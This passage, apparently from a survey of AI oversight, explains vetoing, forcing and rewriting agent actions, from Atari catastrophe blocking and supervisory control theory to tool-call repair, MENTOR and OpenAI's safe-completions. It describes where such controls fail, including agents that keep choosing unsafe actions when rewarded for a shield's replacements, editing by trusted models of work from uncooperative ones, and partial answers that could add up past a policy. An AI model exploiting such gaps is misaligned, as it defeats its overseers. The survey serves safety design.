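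Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the classifier overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. Agents that received large penalties but could still make the catastrophic moves never entirely stopped making them. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another to relearn it.

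The method took a lot of human time, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other Atari games would require years of watching. Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce this burden. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), human operators in robot learning usually have to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the corrective action. In the paper's method, a second learning agent does these tasks, with human takeover as a backstop.

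### Making an event happen

Supervisory control theory now describes exactly what an overseer gains by being able to act. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds *forcible* events, which a supervisor can trigger before anything else happens. A supervisor can force some events that it can't prevent. For example, air traffic control can make a plane land soon but can't keep it in the air forever.

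A veto-only supervisor has to avoid any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden one. With forcing, the designer can keep such a state if the supervisor has a safe way out. Let $B$ be the set of states already removed, $\delta(q,e)$ the state that event $e$ leads to from state $q$, and $U(q)$ and $F(q)$ the uncontrollable and forcible events possible at $q$. The designer now removes $q$ only if

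$$\exists u \in U(q):\ \delta(q,u)\in B \quad\text{and}\quad \forall f\in F(q):\ \delta(q,f)\in B.$$

As with vetoes, the designer removes states from which the task can't be finished, and this procedure gives a single largest set of permitted behaviour.

In one of Reniers and Cai's examples, two machines work in sequence, with room for one part between them. A veto-only supervisor must stop the first machine from starting while that space is full, because it can't stop the machine from finishing once it has started. A forcing supervisor can let the first machine start, because it can make the second machine take the waiting part before the first one finishes, repairing the second machine beforehand if necessary. The theory assumes that forced events always come first, but a real repair might take longer than the first machine needs to finish.

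The same reasoning applies to Gu and Zhu's release agent, which no supervisor could safely let deploy when rollouts completed by themselves. If the supervisor could force a cancellation before a frozen rollout completed, the designer could keep the states in which a rollout is under way, and the agent could deploy. Forcing also makes deadlines enforceable in versions of the theory with clocks, because the supervisor can force an event before the next tick. A bank whose overseer can send confirmations itself could then enforce the rule that a confirmation follows every payment within ten minutes.

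However, forcing rules don't combine as safely as vetoes do. Reniers and Cai give an abstract example that could describe a car about to crash. The supervisor can make the car either brake or swerve. A rule that permits only braking and a rule that permits only swerving are each enforceable alone, but together they permit neither, and the car crashes. Two teams that each add a sound emergency response to the same system could therefore make it less safe.

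Forcing is even harder when the supervisor doesn't see every event. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) study supervisors that can force events but not refuse them. Such a supervisor must give the same command in all situations that look alike to it. If it can't tell a frozen rollout from an ordinary one, and the cancel command works on both, it has to cancel both or neither.

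Tong and Cai call the resulting condition *forcing consistency*. For every observation, there must be one set of forced events that works in every situation consistent with that observation. If any event in the set is possible in a situation, forcing must cut off exactly the continuations the designer wants to exclude. If none is possible, every possible continuation must already be acceptable. They prove that a supervisor can produce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if this condition holds. When it doesn't, there is generally no single best substitute. Two supervisors may each allow behaviour that the other excludes, so the designer has to decide which behaviour is worth keeping.

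### The same rules at a lower cost

In Ray's model, where refusing is always safe, a gate that can substitute actions can't enforce any more rules than one that can only veto them. The proof for vetoes also applies to substitution, because a gate that must leave compliant behaviour unchanged can't replace an action that may still turn out to be part of compliant behaviour. Edit automata can enforce more rules, but only by holding actions back.

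Substitution can still reduce the loss from mistakes. Suppose the gate has a safe replacement for every harmless proposal it would wrongly block, and each replacement loses at most a share $\ell$ of what a block would lose. If the false-block rate is $\alpha$ and the loss from a block counts as 1, the loss from mistakes falls from $\alpha$ to at most $\ell\alpha$. With a false-block rate of 5% and replacements that lose a fifth as much as blocks, the loss is the same as blocking would cause at a false-block rate of 1%. For example, a gate that wrongly flags an email as containing personal information might delete a phone number and send the rest.

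The difficulty is finding safe replacements. Ray treats escalation to a human as another form of substitution, but only when the human always returns a safe action. Ray proves nothing about humans who make mistakes.

### Repairing a refused call

Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such replacements and proves that they comply with the rules. When a tool call is refused, the program tries a limited list of edits meant to preserve what the user wanted. If 60 units of a 100-unit budget are already spent and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40 instead, provided a smaller amount would still serve the user's purpose.

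They ran it on the 1,613 rule-based refusals from their customer-service experiment. It can help only with the 252 that needed different details in the call, and it found a proved correction for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

That is about a third of the fixable refusals but only 5% of all refusals. The agents never received the corrections, because the search ran afterwards. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call without help, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the corrections were useful, though the agents that found them may have had easier tasks.

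The proof covers the rules but not the customer's wishes. A refund to an old card may comply with every rule and be unwelcome, so someone still has to specify which edits preserve the customer's intent.

MENTOR, the guard from Anand and colleagues, does send its corrections to the agent. In the earlier travel example, the refusal includes the exact distance check to run before booking. If the agent requests business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR uses a logic solver to find details that would make the call permitted. It also keeps the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, until a limit on the number of calls is reached.

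In this form MENTOR is still a veto, because the agent can ignore the suggestion. A stronger version also intervenes while the model writes a tool call. It gives zero probability to words that could only lead to a forbidden tool and raises the probability of words that lead to a useful one. This increase grows the longer the agent delays calling the useful tool.

The table gives the share of 51 banking tasks that each agent completed within the rules in all five runs. The standard errors are at most seven percentage points.

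| Agent | No guard | Refusals with suggestions | Suggestions plus changed word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Here the version with more power did worse with every agent, but on another benchmark it helped Llama 3.1, which sometimes failed to follow written suggestions. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gained between 3 and 27 points from suggestions across four sets of tasks.

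These comparisons are with no guard, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the suggestions and how much from the blocking. MENTOR also depends on a language model to translate the written procedure into formal rules, and weaker models did this badly enough to reduce compliance. A mistranslated rule can make a veto block the right call, and in MENTOR it can also result in advice to make the wrong call.

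### Answering part of a question

A chatbot can answer only the safe part of a question instead of answering fully or refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* discusses a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a July 4th show, doing a school project or building explosives.

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked one of these models, o3, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two ways. The model answered the neutral wording in full and flatly refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to judge its own answer instead, declined to give the details even for the neutral wording, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist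 of questions for suppliers.

No overseer edits the answer here. The model learns to write a partial answer itself, which gives any later filter something harmless to accept. During training, one score $s$ between 0 and 1 measures how well an answer complies with the safety policy, and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A seriously harmful answer earns no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, while a refusal with a good explanation and alternatives earns more. However, an answer that breaks the policy slightly can earn more than one that fully complies. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.72, while a compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6.

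Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In one comparison, the two models differed only in their safety training. The model trained on partial answers was safer on prompts that could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe answers were more helpful. The researchers found similar differences between o3 and GPT-5, but those models also differed in many ways besides safety training.

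The tests and the reward both score one answer at a time, so neither would show it if several partial answers added up to something the policy would not have allowed in a single answer.

Some later work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change when the model refuses, but steers it towards explaining the refusal and offering constructive alternatives.

### When the overseer writes the action

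A veto-only overseer's wrongful block prevents an action, but an overseer that can rewrite proposals can also mistakenly create a harmful action that nobody proposed. In the earlier example of a week with 1,000 proposals, the gate missed 2 harmful ones and blocked 67, of which 49 were harmless. If the overseer rewrites all 67 instead, and 3% of the rewritten versions are harmful, there will be about 4 harmful actions instead of 2, but the user will also get about 65 harmless actions that would otherwise not have happened. That trade-off may be acceptable for calendar entries but not for bank transfers.

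Checking the corrected output can recover much of the lost safety. Sankar and colleagues require a corrected call to pass the same gate as any other call. But a language model that checks its own correction may overlook its mistake. A filter also can't reliably remove harm from a prompt by rewriting it if it can't detect that harm.

An editor also needs more skill than a judge. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to avert. A spectator can see that the agent is about to miss the ball, but often no move can save the point because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. In experiments with deliberately uncooperative models, having a weaker but trusted model edit suspicious work could preserve more of the work's usefulness than discarding it, but only to the extent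 that the editor understood the work.

Corrections can also end up in training. *UniIntervene++* describes robot-learning methods that store human corrections as examples to learn from, so a clumsy correction can affect the robot's later behaviour. A method called RLIF instead treats the moment when the human takes over as a penalty, so it learns from the veto without assuming that the replacement was good.

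Replacing actions also makes it harder to tell whether safe behaviour comes from the agent or the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent whose action the shield has replaced. The designer can punish the agent for the unsafe choice, or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions because it receives the replacements' rewards. Even the first method doesn't guarantee that the agent stops, so the shield has to stay on after training. A good safety record is therefore evidence about the agent and the shield together, and a company that reuses the agent without the shield can't rely on it.

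The same problem arises with the €1,400 invoice. Suppose the agent chooses the supplier, an overseer changes the payment to €1,000, and the supplier charges a late fee. To work out what went wrong, the company needs a record of the original proposal, the edit and the reason for it.
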